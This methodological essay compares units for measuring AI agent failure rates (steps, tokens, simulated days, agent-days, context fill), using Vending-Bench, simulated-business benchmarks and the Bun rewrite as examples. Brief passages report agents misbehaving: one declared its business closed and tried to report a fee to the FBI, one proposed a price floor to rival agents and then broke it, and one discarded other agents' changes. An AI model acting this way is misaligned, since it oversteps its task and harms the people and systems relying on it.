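Counting only actions that change something, instead of every step, can leave out the steps where agents go wrong. In 35 of the 47 failed runs in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, the decisive step came no later than the agent's first edit, so in many of these runs a count of edits would still be zero when the decisive error occurred. The agents typically misinterpreted what they had read before they changed any code. Reads made up 81% of decisive steps and 75% of all steps, so reading was at least as risky as the average step.

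Some failures can't be clearly assigned to a single step. In 30 of the same 47 runs, the chance of success fell gradually, while in the other 17 it dropped suddenly. Rahman and colleagues found no single turning point in about 43% of failed runs. Even when there is one, annotators may disagree about which step it is. Wang and colleagues' AI annotator chose the step where the failure originated in 88 runs. Its choice matched the decisive step in an existing set of human labels in 40 runs, came earlier in 37 and later in 11. A comparison between agents needs to use the same rule for assigning failures to steps.

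### New, processed, reasoning and cached tokens

A count of new tokens includes each piece of text once, while a count of processed tokens includes it every time the model reads it. *Reasoning tokens* are those a model writes to work through a problem before it answers or acts. They are new tokens, but some scaffolds remove them from later prompts, so the model doesn't reread them. *Cached tokens* are input tokens for which the server can reuse earlier computation. They still count as processed tokens because they are part of the prompt.

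Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens to the history, and a reasoning model also writes 5,000 reasoning tokens per step that the scaffold discards. Over 100 steps, the reasoning raises new tokens sixfold, from 100,000 to 600,000, but raises processed tokens by only about 10%, from 5.05 million to 5.55 million. If the scaffold instead keeps the reasoning in the history, processed tokens reach 30.3 million.

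*TokenCast* (2026) gives a real example of how rereading inflates the token count. An agent using Qwen3.8-27B had to answer a question about long documents, with a first prompt of 129,714 tokens. It chose an answer in its first call but couldn't save it because a file with the same name already existed. It needed five more calls to sort this out and check the result. The run processed 787,465 tokens, 99.7% of them input, although the last five calls added very little new text.

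Studies of cost count different types of tokens separately because their prices differ. *Context Has a Price* (2026) separates uncached input, cached input and output, and notes that each token added to a prompt is charged again at every later turn. *Beyond Token Savings* (2026) prices cached input at one tenth of the rate for fresh input. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) reports cached tokens in a separate column because they make up most of the raw total but don't represent comparable computation.

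However, price is a poor guide to the risk of failure. If the server loses its cache, the bill rises even though the model reads the same text. For a hazard caused by a long or confusing history, cached tokens should count as much as other input tokens. Most of the rereading is not visible in a log that reports only cost or only uncached tokens.

### Why the hazard seems to fall per processed token

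An agent that adds 1,000 tokens at every step and rereads its whole history, like the earlier one, processes this many tokens in n steps:

1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + n) = 500 × n × (n + 1)

If each step adds 1,000 tokens and the model reprocesses the full history every time, it processes 5.05 million tokens over 100 steps. If the scaffold keeps only the latest 30,000 tokens, the first 30 steps process 465,000 tokens in total and the other 70 process 30,000 each, which adds up to about 2.57 million. A 200,000-token limit would make no difference until after step 200.

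| Steps | New tokens | Processed, 30,000-token memory | Processed, 200,000-token memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30,000 | 0.47 million | 0.47 million |
| 100 | 100,000 | 2.57 million | 5.05 million |
| 200 | 200,000 | 5.57 million | 20.1 million |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 29.6 million | 180.1 million |

If the agent has a constant hazard of 0.0005 per step, its cumulative hazard after 100 steps is 0.05 with either memory. Dividing this by the number of tokens processed gives about 0.019 per million tokens with the smaller memory and 0.010 with the larger. The larger memory seems to roughly halve the failure rate, even though it prevents no failures.

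The hazard also appears to fall during the run. While the history is still growing, processed tokens P are roughly 500 × n², so the number of steps is n = √(P/500). The cumulative hazard is 0.0005 times that number, and the survival probability is

e^(−0.0005 × √(P/500)) = e^(−(P/s)^½), with s = 2 billion tokens

This is the earlier Weibull curve with shape k = ½. At step 10, the model reads about 10,000 tokens per step, and the hazard is 0.05 per million processed tokens. At step 100, it reads about 100,000 tokens per step, and the hazard per million tokens falls to 0.005, even though the agent's risk per step is the same at both points.

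The apparent fall in the hazard ends when the memory is full. With a 30,000-token memory, the hazard levels off at about 0.017 per million tokens from step 30, and with a 200,000-token memory, at 0.0025 from step 200. A single Weibull curve with k = ½ therefore won't fit a run that continues far beyond this point. Counting only new tokens avoids the problem in this example because each step adds the same number, so a constant hazard per step is also constant per new token.

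Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, say that input tokens in coding agents grow exponentially. Their scaffold carries the full history forward at every round, so if each round added about the same number of tokens, total input would grow quadratically. Growth is less regular in scaffolds that compact the history. *Beyond Token Savings* notes that limiting prompt size doesn't limit total consumption, which also depends on the number of calls and includes the tokens used to write summaries.

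### Models that differ in verbosity

Bai and colleagues ran eight models on 500 software problems, four times each, with the same scaffold. Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5. The models ranked similarly by token use on the 230 problems that all of them solved and the 100 that none solved, so the difference was not mainly due to some models attempting harder work. These totals are of limited use for newer models, but they show how much token counts can differ on identical tasks.

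The scaffold also affects cost. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites a comparison in which the cost per completed software feature varied about 2.5-fold between scaffolds using the same model. It also cites an experiment in which removing 38.4% of tool-output tokens raised the bill by 6.8%, because the agent took extra turns to recover the missing information.

In a hypothetical example, two models each fail 10% of the time on the same task. Model A takes 20 long steps and model B takes 50 short ones.

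| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 20 | 50 |
| New tokens per step | 2,000 | 400 |
| New tokens in total | 40,000 | 20,000 |
| Processed tokens with full history | 420,000 | 510,000 |
| Hazard per 100 steps | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| Hazard per 10,000 new tokens | 0.026 | 0.053 |
| Hazard per million processed tokens | 0.25 | 0.21 |

B looks 2.5 times as reliable as A per step, but half as reliable per new token. They look similarly reliable per processed token, but only because A's longer steps offset B's larger number of calls. If the scaffold kept only the latest 10,000 tokens, A would process 180,000 tokens and B 380,000, so B would look about twice as reliable per processed token.

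Failure can further distort token counts. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) examined coding agents on bugs that require changes in several places. Failed repairs used more input tokens than successful ones: 32.5% more for Codex, 44.1% more for Qwen Code and 440.4% more for Gemini CLI. Suppose Codex and Gemini CLI each solved 50 of 100 bugs and used one million input tokens per success. Codex would have one failure per 2.3 million tokens and Gemini CLI one per 6.4 million. Gemini CLI would look nearly three times as reliable because it used so many more tokens when it failed.

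Steps are the better default for runs of one model in one scaffold, if the researcher counts sub-agents' calls and dates each failure to when the trouble began. New tokens are worth testing when steps vary greatly in size, since a step that returns a whole manual gives the model more to misread than one that returns a file name. Processed tokens are the hardest to interpret because they also reflect the scaffold's memory limit. None of these counts alone gives a fair comparison of failure rates between models with different habits. It is fairer to compare failures per unit of assigned work, such as a bug to repair or a customer request to answer.

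## Simulated days and real elapsed time

A simulated day can serve as a unit of assigned work. If every simulated day brings the same rent, customers and deliveries, a model that writes little and one that writes a lot have the same job to do each day. In most simulations, however, the agent decides how fast the calendar moves. An agent can't change the pace of real time, but how much it does in an hour depends on the speed of servers and tools.

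### Vending-Bench

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, released Vending-Bench (Backlund and Petersson) in February 2025. The models it tested are long out of date, but the paper is still useful because it reports both the day on which each model's sales stopped and how far through the run that day fell.

The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 fee each simulated day. It looks for suppliers, emails them orders, and tells a sub-agent to stock the machine, set prices and collect the cash. Suppliers reply overnight. Once a day, the simulation calculates sales from the prices, the weekday, the season, the weather and the variety of goods. Using any tool moves the simulated clock forward. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times.

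Most failures began after a supplier confirmed an order and gave an expected delivery date. On the morning of that date, the agent told the sub-agent to stock the goods, which were not due until later in the day, and the sub-agent reported an error. The agent only had to wait, but it often spent the rest of the run on a problem that didn't exist. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed, noticed that it was still being charged the daily fee, and tried to report the charge to the FBI as a cybercrime.

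The risk in this case comes with each order, so an agent that orders weekly faces it 52 times in a simulated year, and one that orders monthly faces it 12 times. Simulated days measure exposure well only if the agents order about equally often, while a count of deliveries would measure it directly.

### When sales stopped

The table gives Backlund and Petersson's averages for nine models. The last column is a rough message count, calculated by multiplying the share of the run by 2,000. One step produces about two messages, the model's reply and the response to it.

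| Model | Day sales stopped | Share of simulated days | Rough message count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 102 | 82.2% | 1,640 |
| o3-mini | 86 | 80.3% | 1,610 |
| GPT-4o mini | 71 | 73.2% | 1,460 |
| GPT-4o | 65 | 50.3% | 1,010 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50 | 55.7% | 1,110 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 35 | 43.8% | 880 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 25 | 15.8% | 320 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15 | 42.4% | 850 |
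| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 8 | 12.9% | 260 |

GPT-4o kept selling for 15 days longer than Gemini 2.0 Flash but stopped after about 100 fewer messages. Gemini 2.0 Pro lasted 10 days longer than Gemini 1.5 Flash but stopped after fewer than half as many messages. The other 34 of the 36 pairs are in the same order on both scales, though the gaps can differ a lot. For example, Gemini 1.5 Pro lasted more than twice as many days as Gemini 1.5 Flash but only about 30 messages longer.

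The two scales give different results because the models worked at different paces. On these rough figures, Gemini 1.5 Flash used about 57 messages per simulated day and Gemini 2.0 Pro used about 13.

The message counts are estimates because the published figures are shares of simulated days, and multiplying them by 2,000 assumes that each run's messages were spread evenly over its days. Tool use generally declined during a run, so early days took more messages than late ones and the estimates are too low. For other runs, the estimates are too high. In the worst o3-mini run, the agent made no valid tool call in roughly the last 1,300 messages, so all of its simulated days passed within the first 700. If sales stopped 80% of the way through those days, they stopped before message 700, while the formula gives 1,600. The formula also overstates the count for runs that ended early, such as a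 Claude 3.5 Sonnet run of 1,076 messages.

Averages of five runs can also mislead. Four of Gemini 1.5 Flash's five runs failed within a few days without a single sale, so "day 15" doesn't describe a typical run. If those four runs counted as zero, the model's average share could not exceed 20%. The published average is 42.4%, so some runs without sales must have counted as more than zero. Gemini 2.0 Pro's figures probably come from a single run, because its average net worth equals its lowest to the cent and its average and lowest sales are both 118 units. The human baseline, which was a single run, shows the same match. The larger reversal in the table is therefore less trustworthy than the smaller one, which could itself easily be chance.

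Simulated days can also be misleading when observation ends before a failure. In the human baseline, one person ran the business for five hours, reached day 67 and was still selling. Measured in days, the human ranks behind GPT-4o mini, which stopped selling at day 71 on average. Day 67 is a censored value, so averaging it with real failures treats the end of observation as a failure. The same problem affects any model still selling at the 2,000-message limit, which comes after fewer simulated days for models that use more messages per day.

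### Later simulated businesses

Newer simulations mostly fix the number of simulated days and let the number of steps vary. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes Vending-Bench 2 as a simulated year with five runs per model. The benchmark adds dishonest suppliers, late or failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, and Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000.

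A fixed calendar gives every model the same number of days, but its length can still decide the ranking. AI Engineer (2026), a conference organizer, published a talk that charts Vending-Bench balances over simulated time. GPT-5.5 overtook Claude Fable 5 only late in the run, so a shorter calendar would have reversed their order.

Other simulations differ widely in how much work fits into a day. The step counts below come from *E-Commerce Bench*, except for AutoVend's, which are tool calls. YC-Bench simulates a startup, and MerchantBench an online store. In AutoVend (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), each model runs 20 vending machines with a shared warehouse.

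| Simulation | Simulated days | Steps per run | Steps per simulated day |
|---|---|---|---|
| YC-Bench | 365 | about 500 | 1.4 |
| MerchantBench | 365 | about 700 | 1.9 |
| *RetailBench* (2026) | 180 | about 1,000 | 5.6 |
| *E-Commerce Bench* | 365 | 1,000–4,000 | 2.7–11 |
| Vending-Bench 2 | 365 | 3,000–6,000 | 8–16 |
| AutoVend | 180 | 517–3,950 | 2.9–22 |

An agent with a constant hazard of 0.0005 per step would have a hazard of 0.0007 per simulated day in YC-Bench and between 0.004 and 0.008 in Vending-Bench 2. Failure rates per simulated day are therefore not comparable across simulations, even for the same model.

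Even within one simulation, models take different numbers of steps to cover the same simulated time. In *E-Commerce Bench*, Claude Opus 4.7 completed the year in 432 turns and Gemini 3.5 Flash took 2,628. One turn may contain a dozen tool calls, so the gap is partly due to how many calls each model puts in a turn. In AutoVend, tool calls take no simulated time, and the date changes when the agent ends the day. GPT-6.1 Sol made an average of 22 tool calls per simulated day, and Kimi K3 made 3.

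More tool calls didn't reliably bring higher earnings. GPT-6.1 Sol made the most calls and earned the most, but GLM-5.3-Flash came second in earnings with 670 calls, ahead of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with 2,118.

None of the 15 AutoVend runs ended with less money than it started with. We can still put an upper limit on the failure rate, but the limit depends on the unit used to measure the runs. A common limit after n units without a failure is 3/n, because at that rate the chance of seeing no failures would be e^(−3), or about 5%. Each model completed three runs of 180 days, so the limit for every model is 0.0056 losing runs per simulated day. Per tool call, the limit is 0.00025 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.0019 for Kimi K3, which is more than seven times as high because Kimi K3 made fewer calls.

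Shi and colleagues did find signs of decline. In 13 of the 15 runs, the business grew more slowly on days 136–165 than on days 16–45. They caution that the weather, the holidays and the stock on hand also changed between the two periods, so the agents may not have caused the slowdown. A cleaner test would start new agents on day 136 with the same stock and cash as the agents that had worked since day 1, then compare the two groups.

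Bankruptcy is easier to date than poor management. In *E-Commerce Bench*, four of the 18 models went bankrupt, each in only some of its five runs. *RetailBench*, which simulates a supermarket, identifies three recurring failures: agents gather too little evidence, decide superficially and lack a consistent long-term policy. These failures have no obvious start date, so a researcher must choose a threshold, such as a week with empty shelves, before calculating a hazard rate on any time scale.

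Some simulations include several agents, so an agent's hazard depends partly on the others. *CoffeeBench* (2026) simulates 90 days in a coffee supply chain with six firms, each run by an agent. The model under test runs one roaster, and the same background model runs the other five firms in every test. Vending-Bench's competitive version pits current models against one another. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it, while Claude Opus 5 finished the year with the highest average balance, $11,182. A bankruptcy rate per simulated day from such a contest would be specific to that set of rivals.

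### How an agent controls the calendar

An agent that skips most of a simulated day takes fewer steps in it, which lowers its hazard per day even if its hazard per step is unchanged. Suppose two agents have the same constant hazard of 0.0005 per step. One takes 10 steps every day. The other takes 10 steps on one day in five and skips each of the other four with a single step, so it averages 2.8 steps per day. Their hazards per simulated day are 0.005 and 0.0014. The first has a 16% chance of surviving a simulated year, and the second has a 60% chance.

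Skipping to the next day was common in Vending-Bench. For periods, o3-mini only waited for the next day, without restocking or writing to suppliers. When Backlund and Petersson removed the daily fee for GPT-4o mini, sales did not increase, and the model seemed to get stuck in loops of waiting. In *E-Commerce Bench*, skipping uses no simulated minutes, but the agent loses the rest of its ten-hour working day.

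An idle business can take a long time to run out of money. An agent that starts with $500, pays a daily fee of $2, and buys and sells nothing can cover the fee for 250 days. The rule of ten missed payments then ends the run at about day 260. If the log records only bankruptcy as a failure, this agent appears to have survived for 260 days, even though it never did any work.

An agent can also stop simulated days from passing. The o3-mini run described above began to go wrong when the agent mistook goods in transit for delivered ones. Later, it wrote the names of tools as ordinary text instead of calling them. It repeatedly announced that it was moving to the next day, but no day passed. The scaffold answered each of these messages by reminding the agent to use its tools, until the run reached the limit of 2,000 messages.

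Simulated days may also have stopped advancing in the Claude 3.5 Sonnet run that wrote to the FBI. At message 411 of 1,076, the agent reported $476 in remaining funds, which is also the lowest final net worth of any Sonnet run. If that final figure belongs to this run, the agent paid no fees during the last 665 messages, and with money left and no days passing, it could not go bankrupt.

Skipping adds simulated days in which little can go wrong, while freezing adds messages in which nothing more can go wrong, so they distort different time scales. For example, dating the o3-mini failure to the end of the run, at message 2,000, instead of near message 700 makes the model look almost three times as durable per message but doesn't change its age at failure in simulated days.

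Frozen runs should also count as failures, since they stopped because the agent had failed. For example, if two of ten runs of a simulated year go bankrupt on day 200, two freeze on day 100 and six finish, the runs cover 2,790 simulated days in total. Treating the frozen runs as incomplete gives a hazard of 2/2,790, or 0.0007 per day, while counting them as failures gives 4/2,790, or 0.0014.

*E-Commerce Bench* ends a run after three turns without a tool call, and every tool except the skip uses up simulated minutes, so an agent can't stay on the same date for long. The three-turn rule lets a researcher date a freeze to within three turns, but not detect an agent that skips every day. To detect that, a researcher could count only days on which the agent did something other than skip, and record a failure after a set number of idle days in a row. That number has to fit the business, because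 a vending machine with full shelves may need nothing for several days.

### Serving speed, waiting and idle time

The number of steps an agent takes per hour of real time depends on the equipment as well as on the agent. The table shows an agent with a constant hazard of 0.0005 per step under various working conditions. A *rate limit* is a provider's cap on how much a customer may use a model in a given period.

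| Working conditions | Steps per elapsed hour | Failures per elapsed hour |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds per step | 180 | 0.090 |
| Slower server, 40 seconds per step | 90 | 0.045 |
| 20 seconds per step, rate limit of 100 steps an hour | 100 | 0.050 |
| 20 seconds per step, plus 100 seconds for a slow tool | 30 | 0.015 |
| 20 seconds per step, 8 hours a day, idle for 16 | 60 on average | 0.030 |

The failure rate per hour varies sixfold, although the agent behaves the same way throughout. If a provider installed faster servers halfway through a trial, the agent would then seem less reliable. Comparing two models' failure rates per hour partly compares their providers' hardware.

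Counting only *active time*, the hours in which the model is generating text or a tool is working, removes idle time and brings the last row back to 0.090 failures per active hour. It doesn't correct for a slow server, because the model still counts as active when it writes slowly. A log therefore needs the start and end of each call. Ruby on Rails (2026), the project behind a widely used web framework, has released 792 runs by coding agents, each with its steps, tokens, cost and wall-clock time. These totals are enough to calculate each run's average pace, but they don't show how much of the time was spent on the model and how much on the test suite.

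Simulated time also passes much faster than real time in Vending-Bench. The o3-mini run that reached day 222 probably took no more than ten real hours, as most runs do, so simulated time passed more than 500 times as fast as real time. The test could reveal mistakes about deliveries, which follow the simulated calendar, but hardly any problems that depend on real weeks passing, such as an expired login. Anthropic describes a small physical shop, which would run in real time, as the logical next step after Vending-Bench.

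### Elapsed days and agent-days

When several agents work at once, elapsed time no longer measures how much work they have done. An *agent-day* is one agent running for one day, so two agents that run for three days accumulate six agent-days. If 64 agents work independently and in parallel, each with a hazard of 0.15 per day, their combined hazard is 9.6 per day. The first failure then comes after 2.5 hours on average, even though each agent is as reliable as it would be alone. The combined hazard is the rate to use when all 64 agents must succeed, and the rate per agent-day is better for comparing models.

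A recent software project shows how much the two measures can differ. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how AI agents took 11 days to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. The original had 535,496 lines of code. Sumner used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 in about 50 *workflows*, scripted loops in which some agents write code and others review it. At the peak, four workflows ran at once with 16 agents each. These are Sumner's own figures, and he works for Anthropic, which makes the model and owns Bun.

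If all 64 agents had been active the whole time, the project would have taken 704 agent-days. The true figure is certainly lower. The agents fixed compiler errors in groups of four, where one proposed a fix, two reviewed it and one applied the result. If these steps happened in sequence, at most half of the agents were working at any moment during this work.

The token count gives another estimate of agent-days. The agents wrote 690 million tokens before the merge. At an assumed 50 tokens per second, one agent writes 4.3 million tokens a day, so this much text takes about 160 agent-days, excluding time spent reading prompts and waiting for tools. The project's size in agent-days is therefore uncertain by a factor of about four, even though its elapsed time is known to the day.

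Activity also varied widely over the 11 days. Sumner's log contains 6,502 commits (saved sets of changes), of which 3,806 date from May 6 and 55 from May 10. On May 6, agents made 695 commits between 10 and 11 a.m. and three between 1 and 2 p.m. Commits are a poor substitute for steps, because three commits on May 4 added over 250,000 lines, but these days would be unequal by any reasonable count.

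Part of the unevenness came from the machine's disk, which Sumner had left at a slow default setting. A single slow search command could freeze all reading and writing for minutes. A ten-minute freeze adds ten minutes of elapsed time and, with 64 agents waiting, almost 11 agent-hours in which the agents do hardly any work and make hardly any mistakes. Measuring in agent-days therefore corrects for the number of agents running in parallel, but not for the time they spend waiting.

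Outside accounts divide the time by stage. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* allots about two days to the first translation and about 12 hours to the compiler errors. Twelve hours with 64 agents is at most 32 agent-days, so half a day on the calendar may contain a month of agent time. (The article puts the number of errors at about 1,600, where Sumner has about 16,000.)

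Any defect rate for the project depends heavily on the unit. Sumner reports 19 known regressions, things that used to work but broke in the new version. That is 1.7 per elapsed day, 0.12 per agent-day if the project took 160 agent-days, or 0.03 per agent-day if it took 704. None of these figures is a hazard rate for a run, because people found the defects after the merge and most of the agents that caused them presumably finished their tasks normally.

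Agents that share a machine also don't fail independently. About two minutes into the full translation, one agent ran a command that set aside uncommitted changes in the shared folder, another restored changes, and a third discarded them. Sumner banned such commands and later split the work across four separate copies of the code. The machine ran out of disk space and crashed several times, which presumably stopped many agents at once. The hazard per agent-day can therefore rise with the number of agents, so a rate measured with one agent may be too low for 64.

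Also, no single agent ran for the full 11 days. The writers and reviewers worked in separate context windows on separate pieces of code, and Sumner watched the workflows for most of the period and changed their instructions when something went wrong. The project is evidence that agents can complete a large task as many limited ones under supervision, but it has little bearing on whether a single agent would still be working properly after 11 days alone.

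## Whether context fill can serve as a clock

Context fill cannot serve as a clock because it can decrease during a run. It can also stop rising while the run continues. Its appeal is that an agent that has filled most of its context window has usually been working for some time, and that fill is closely related to a suspected cause of failure, a long and cluttered history.

### One run under two scaffolds

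Suppose a model has a context window of 100,000 tokens and each step adds 1,000 tokens to the history. One scaffold compacts the history to 10,000 tokens whenever it reaches 80,000. Another uses a *sliding window*, which drops the oldest text to make room for new text once the context window is full. The token count below leaves out the summaries.

| Step | New tokens since the start | Fill with compaction | Fill with a sliding window |
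|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40,000 | 40% | 40% |
| 79 | 79,000 | 79% | 79% |
| 81 | 81,000 | 11% | 81% |
| 110 | 110,000 | 40% | 100% |
| 180 | 180,000 | 40% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 20% | 100% |

With compaction, context fill is 40% at steps 40, 110 and 180, so the chance of surviving to 40% fill depends on which of those steps is meant. With a sliding window, fill reaches 100% at step 100 and stays there. If the hazard is 0.0005 per step, 95% of runs survive to step 100 and 61% to step 1,000, but fill is the same at both steps.

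The number of new tokens since the start never falls, so it does qualify as a clock. It is easily confused with fill because the two rise together until the scaffold first removes something from the context. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) separates a similar pair of measures, the total length of all the conversations in a run and the length of the longest one. In the paper's most extreme scaffold, the model takes one action, updates a summary and starts a fresh conversation. The longest conversation in a typical run was only 7,000 to 9,000 tokens, so a reader could infer almost nothing from fill about how many actions the agent had taken.

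### Vending-Bench's test of full memory

Backlund and Petersson checked whether their vending agents failed because the memory, a history limited to 30,000 tokens, filled up. Across nine models, the average day on which sales stopped was only weakly correlated (0.167) with the average day on which the memory filled. On average, seven of the nine models kept selling after their memory was full, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet continued for another 51 days. Backlund and Petersson concluded that growing input could not be the sole explanation for the failures.

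The low correlation depends on one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling on day 25 but didn't fill its memory until day 111. Its averages probably come from a single run. Recalculating the correlation from the published averages without this model gives about 0.81, a figure not in the paper.

A high correlation between the day an agent fills its memory and the day it fails wouldn't show that full memory causes failure, because the agent's pace affects both dates. For example, three hypothetical agents might all fill their memory at step 300 and fail at step 600 for an unrelated reason. The agent that takes 5 steps a day fills its memory on day 60 and fails on day 120. At 10 steps a day, the dates are day 30 and day 60, and at 20 steps a day they are day 15 and day 30. The correlation between the dates is 1, but only because faster agents reach both steps sooner.

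The long gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet doesn't rule out a link between full memory and failure. Suppose an agent can't fail until its memory is full and has a hazard of 0.02 per day from then on. Sales would still continue for an average of 50 days after the memory filled, even though every failure required full memory. A more informative test would compare failures per message before and after the memory filled in each run.

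In these runs, "full" meant that the memory had reached 30,000 tokens. The models could accept between 100,000 and 2 million tokens, so a full memory took up between 1.5% and 30% of their context windows. The comparison therefore provides no evidence about windows that are close to their real limit.

Backlund and Petersson also varied the memory directly, which avoids the problem of pace. They ran GPT-4o mini with memories of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, and the agents with larger memories did worse. This suggests that longer inputs can do harm, but the evidence is weak because each setting had only five runs. With the standard memory, only two of the five increased their net worth, so a few lucky runs could explain the whole difference. The comparison also used scores such as net worth instead of failure times. Even the agents with 10,000 tokens of memory deteriorated, so failure doesn't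 require long input.

### Fill as a condition that changes the hazard

Fill is more useful as a *covariate*, a condition that raises or lowers the hazard on another clock. With steps as the clock, a simple model is

hazard at step t = h₀(t) × e^(β × f(t))

Here f(t) is the fill at the start of step t, from 0 to 1, and h₀(t) is the hazard the agent would have with an empty window. A fuller window raises the hazard if β is positive and lowers it if β is negative, in which case the extra history helps. This is a Cox model with a covariate that changes during the run. Li and colleagues included prompt length in their Cox model of conversations in the same way.

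For hazards counted in whole steps, a researcher can add fill to the logistic model in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, which gives

log(h(t) / (1 − h(t))) = α_t + β × f(t) + effects of the model and other fixed conditions

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of failing at step t, and α_t is a separate baseline for each step.

Suppose the hazard is 0.0005 per step when the context window is empty and four times that when it is full (β = 1.39). Under the compacting scaffold in the table, fill mostly moves between 10% and 80%, and 38% of runs survive 1,000 steps. With the sliding window, fill stays at 100% after step 100, and 15% of runs survive 1,000 steps.

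Adding up e^(β × f(t)) over the steps gives a count of weighted steps, where a step with a full window counts as four. The 1,000 steps come to about 1,900 weighted steps with compaction and about 3,800 with the sliding window. If the model is right, weighted steps are an ideal time scale, even though fill itself can't be one.

Compaction may not be as harmless as this example suggests. Belcak and colleagues describe an agent that must recall one particular result from a long series of coin tosses. If the summaries drop old results, the agent will eventually fail unless the scaffold saves the full record somewhere the agent can search. A model of real runs may therefore need another term for the number of compactions so far.

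Estimating β also requires runs in which fill and step number don't always rise together. Before the first compaction in the example, fill rises by exactly 1% of the window per step, so a hazard that depends on fill looks the same as one that depends on steps. Compaction separates them, because steps 79 and 81 are almost equally late in the run but have very different fill. Setting the compaction threshold at random for each run would separate them better, because a looping agent can fill its own window with error messages, so high fill can be a result of the agent's trouble rather than its cause.

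### How input length affects accuracy

The likely sign and size of β depend on whether long inputs make models less accurate. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) inserted irrelevant text between the information and the question in short problems. With 30,000 tokens of input, Llama 3.1 8B could still recite the relevant text word for word for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice questions, but its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%. Replacing the irrelevant text with blank space usually reduced the losses without removing them. Larger models lost less accuracy. With up to 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost at most 8.5 points on any of the four tasks.

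Du and colleagues then hid the filler from the model while keeping the relevant text at the same distance from the question. Accuracy still fell, which they took as evidence that length alone reduces accuracy. Liu (2026) disputes this in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*. In Liu's test, a small model had to find a four-digit code in up to 32,000 tokens of text. Hiding the filler lowered accuracy by 46 points, while leaving it visible did not lower accuracy at all. Liu attributes the drop to the gaps that hidden text leaves in token positions, which do not occur in training.

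Competing information did reduce accuracy. When Liu filled the same space with statements in the same format as the answer, some of which gave a different code for the same item, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%. At a fixed length of 2,048 tokens, the loss grew with the number of contradictory statements. *Unable to Forget* (2025) similarly reports that models retrieved an item less accurately the more often it had been updated, regardless of input length.

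An agent's history contains many outdated values that compete with current ones. After 60 days, a vending agent may have 60 stock counts, only one of them current. Two runs with the same context fill can therefore face different risks because one contains more outdated values. The number of outdated values in the prompt might predict failure better than the prompt's length, though neither study tested agents. Liu's main results come from models with at most 3 billion parameters and a single artificial task. Liu also found that 4,096 tokens of blank space lowered one small model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 59.1% to 36.0%, so length can still matter for reasoning.

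Tests of agents are closer to the practical question but harder to interpret. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) cites research in which web agents completed 40–50% of short tasks but fewer than 10% when the same tasks came within a longer history. In *LOCA-bench* (2026), most models exceeded 70% accuracy when the description of the agent's environment took up 8,000 tokens, and accuracy dropped quickly as the description grew. But a larger environment also gives the agent more to find, and beyond 96,000 tokens the number of tool calls stopped rising for most agents. They may therefore have failed because they read too little rather than because their context windows were too full.

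*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* tried to separate the effect of step count from that of context length by giving models the same sequence of operations with either the full history or a shortened one. Each doubling of the number of operations cut the odds of success by about a third with the full history and by half with the shortened one. The paper concludes that steps cause the decline and context length does not. But shortening the history may have removed information the model needed, which would hide any benefit of a shorter input. In a third version, which delivered every operation in a single turn, success declined about as fast as with the full history. The number of operations therefore seems to matter more than the number of model calls.

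Belcak and colleagues tested much stronger models and found that compaction had little effect on accuracy. On six sets of long tasks, they compared keeping the full history with compacting it at limits from 8,000 to 48,000 tokens. Accuracy changed by −3.7 to +5.6 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and by −3.3 to +4.4 points for GPT 5.6 Sol. But few of these runs came near a full window even without compaction. On one set of software problems, the median full-history run peaked at 32,000 tokens for Opus, 16% of its window, and at 18,000 for GPT 5.6 Sol, less than 2% of its window. These results make a large positive β unlikely at low fill but don't rule one out when the window is nearly full.

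A larger window can also improve scores. In *EdgeBench*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.8 for 12 hours on 42 tasks with a window of either 200,000 or 1 million tokens. The agent with the larger window led by 5.8 points after two hours and by 4.4 points after twelve. This is the opposite of the result for GPT-4o mini in Vending-Bench. The newer model may handle long histories better, or the larger window may have led to fewer lossy compactions. Like net worth, these scores measure performance, not time to failure.

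### Number of tokens or share of the window

A prompt of 30,000 tokens is 94% of a 32,000-token window but 3% of a 1-million-token window. To compare models with different windows, a researcher has to know whether the number of tokens or the share of the window matters.

The best evidence for measuring context fill as a share of the window comes from Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*. They tested six models with windows from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, setting the input length as a share of each window. Up to about half of the window, models found information more easily at the beginning and end of the input than in the middle. Beyond half, the advantage of the beginning faded, while information near the end remained easy to find. This pattern followed the share of the window filled across models. It could matter for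 agents, whose instructions usually come first, but the researchers measured where models find information, not how often they fail overall.

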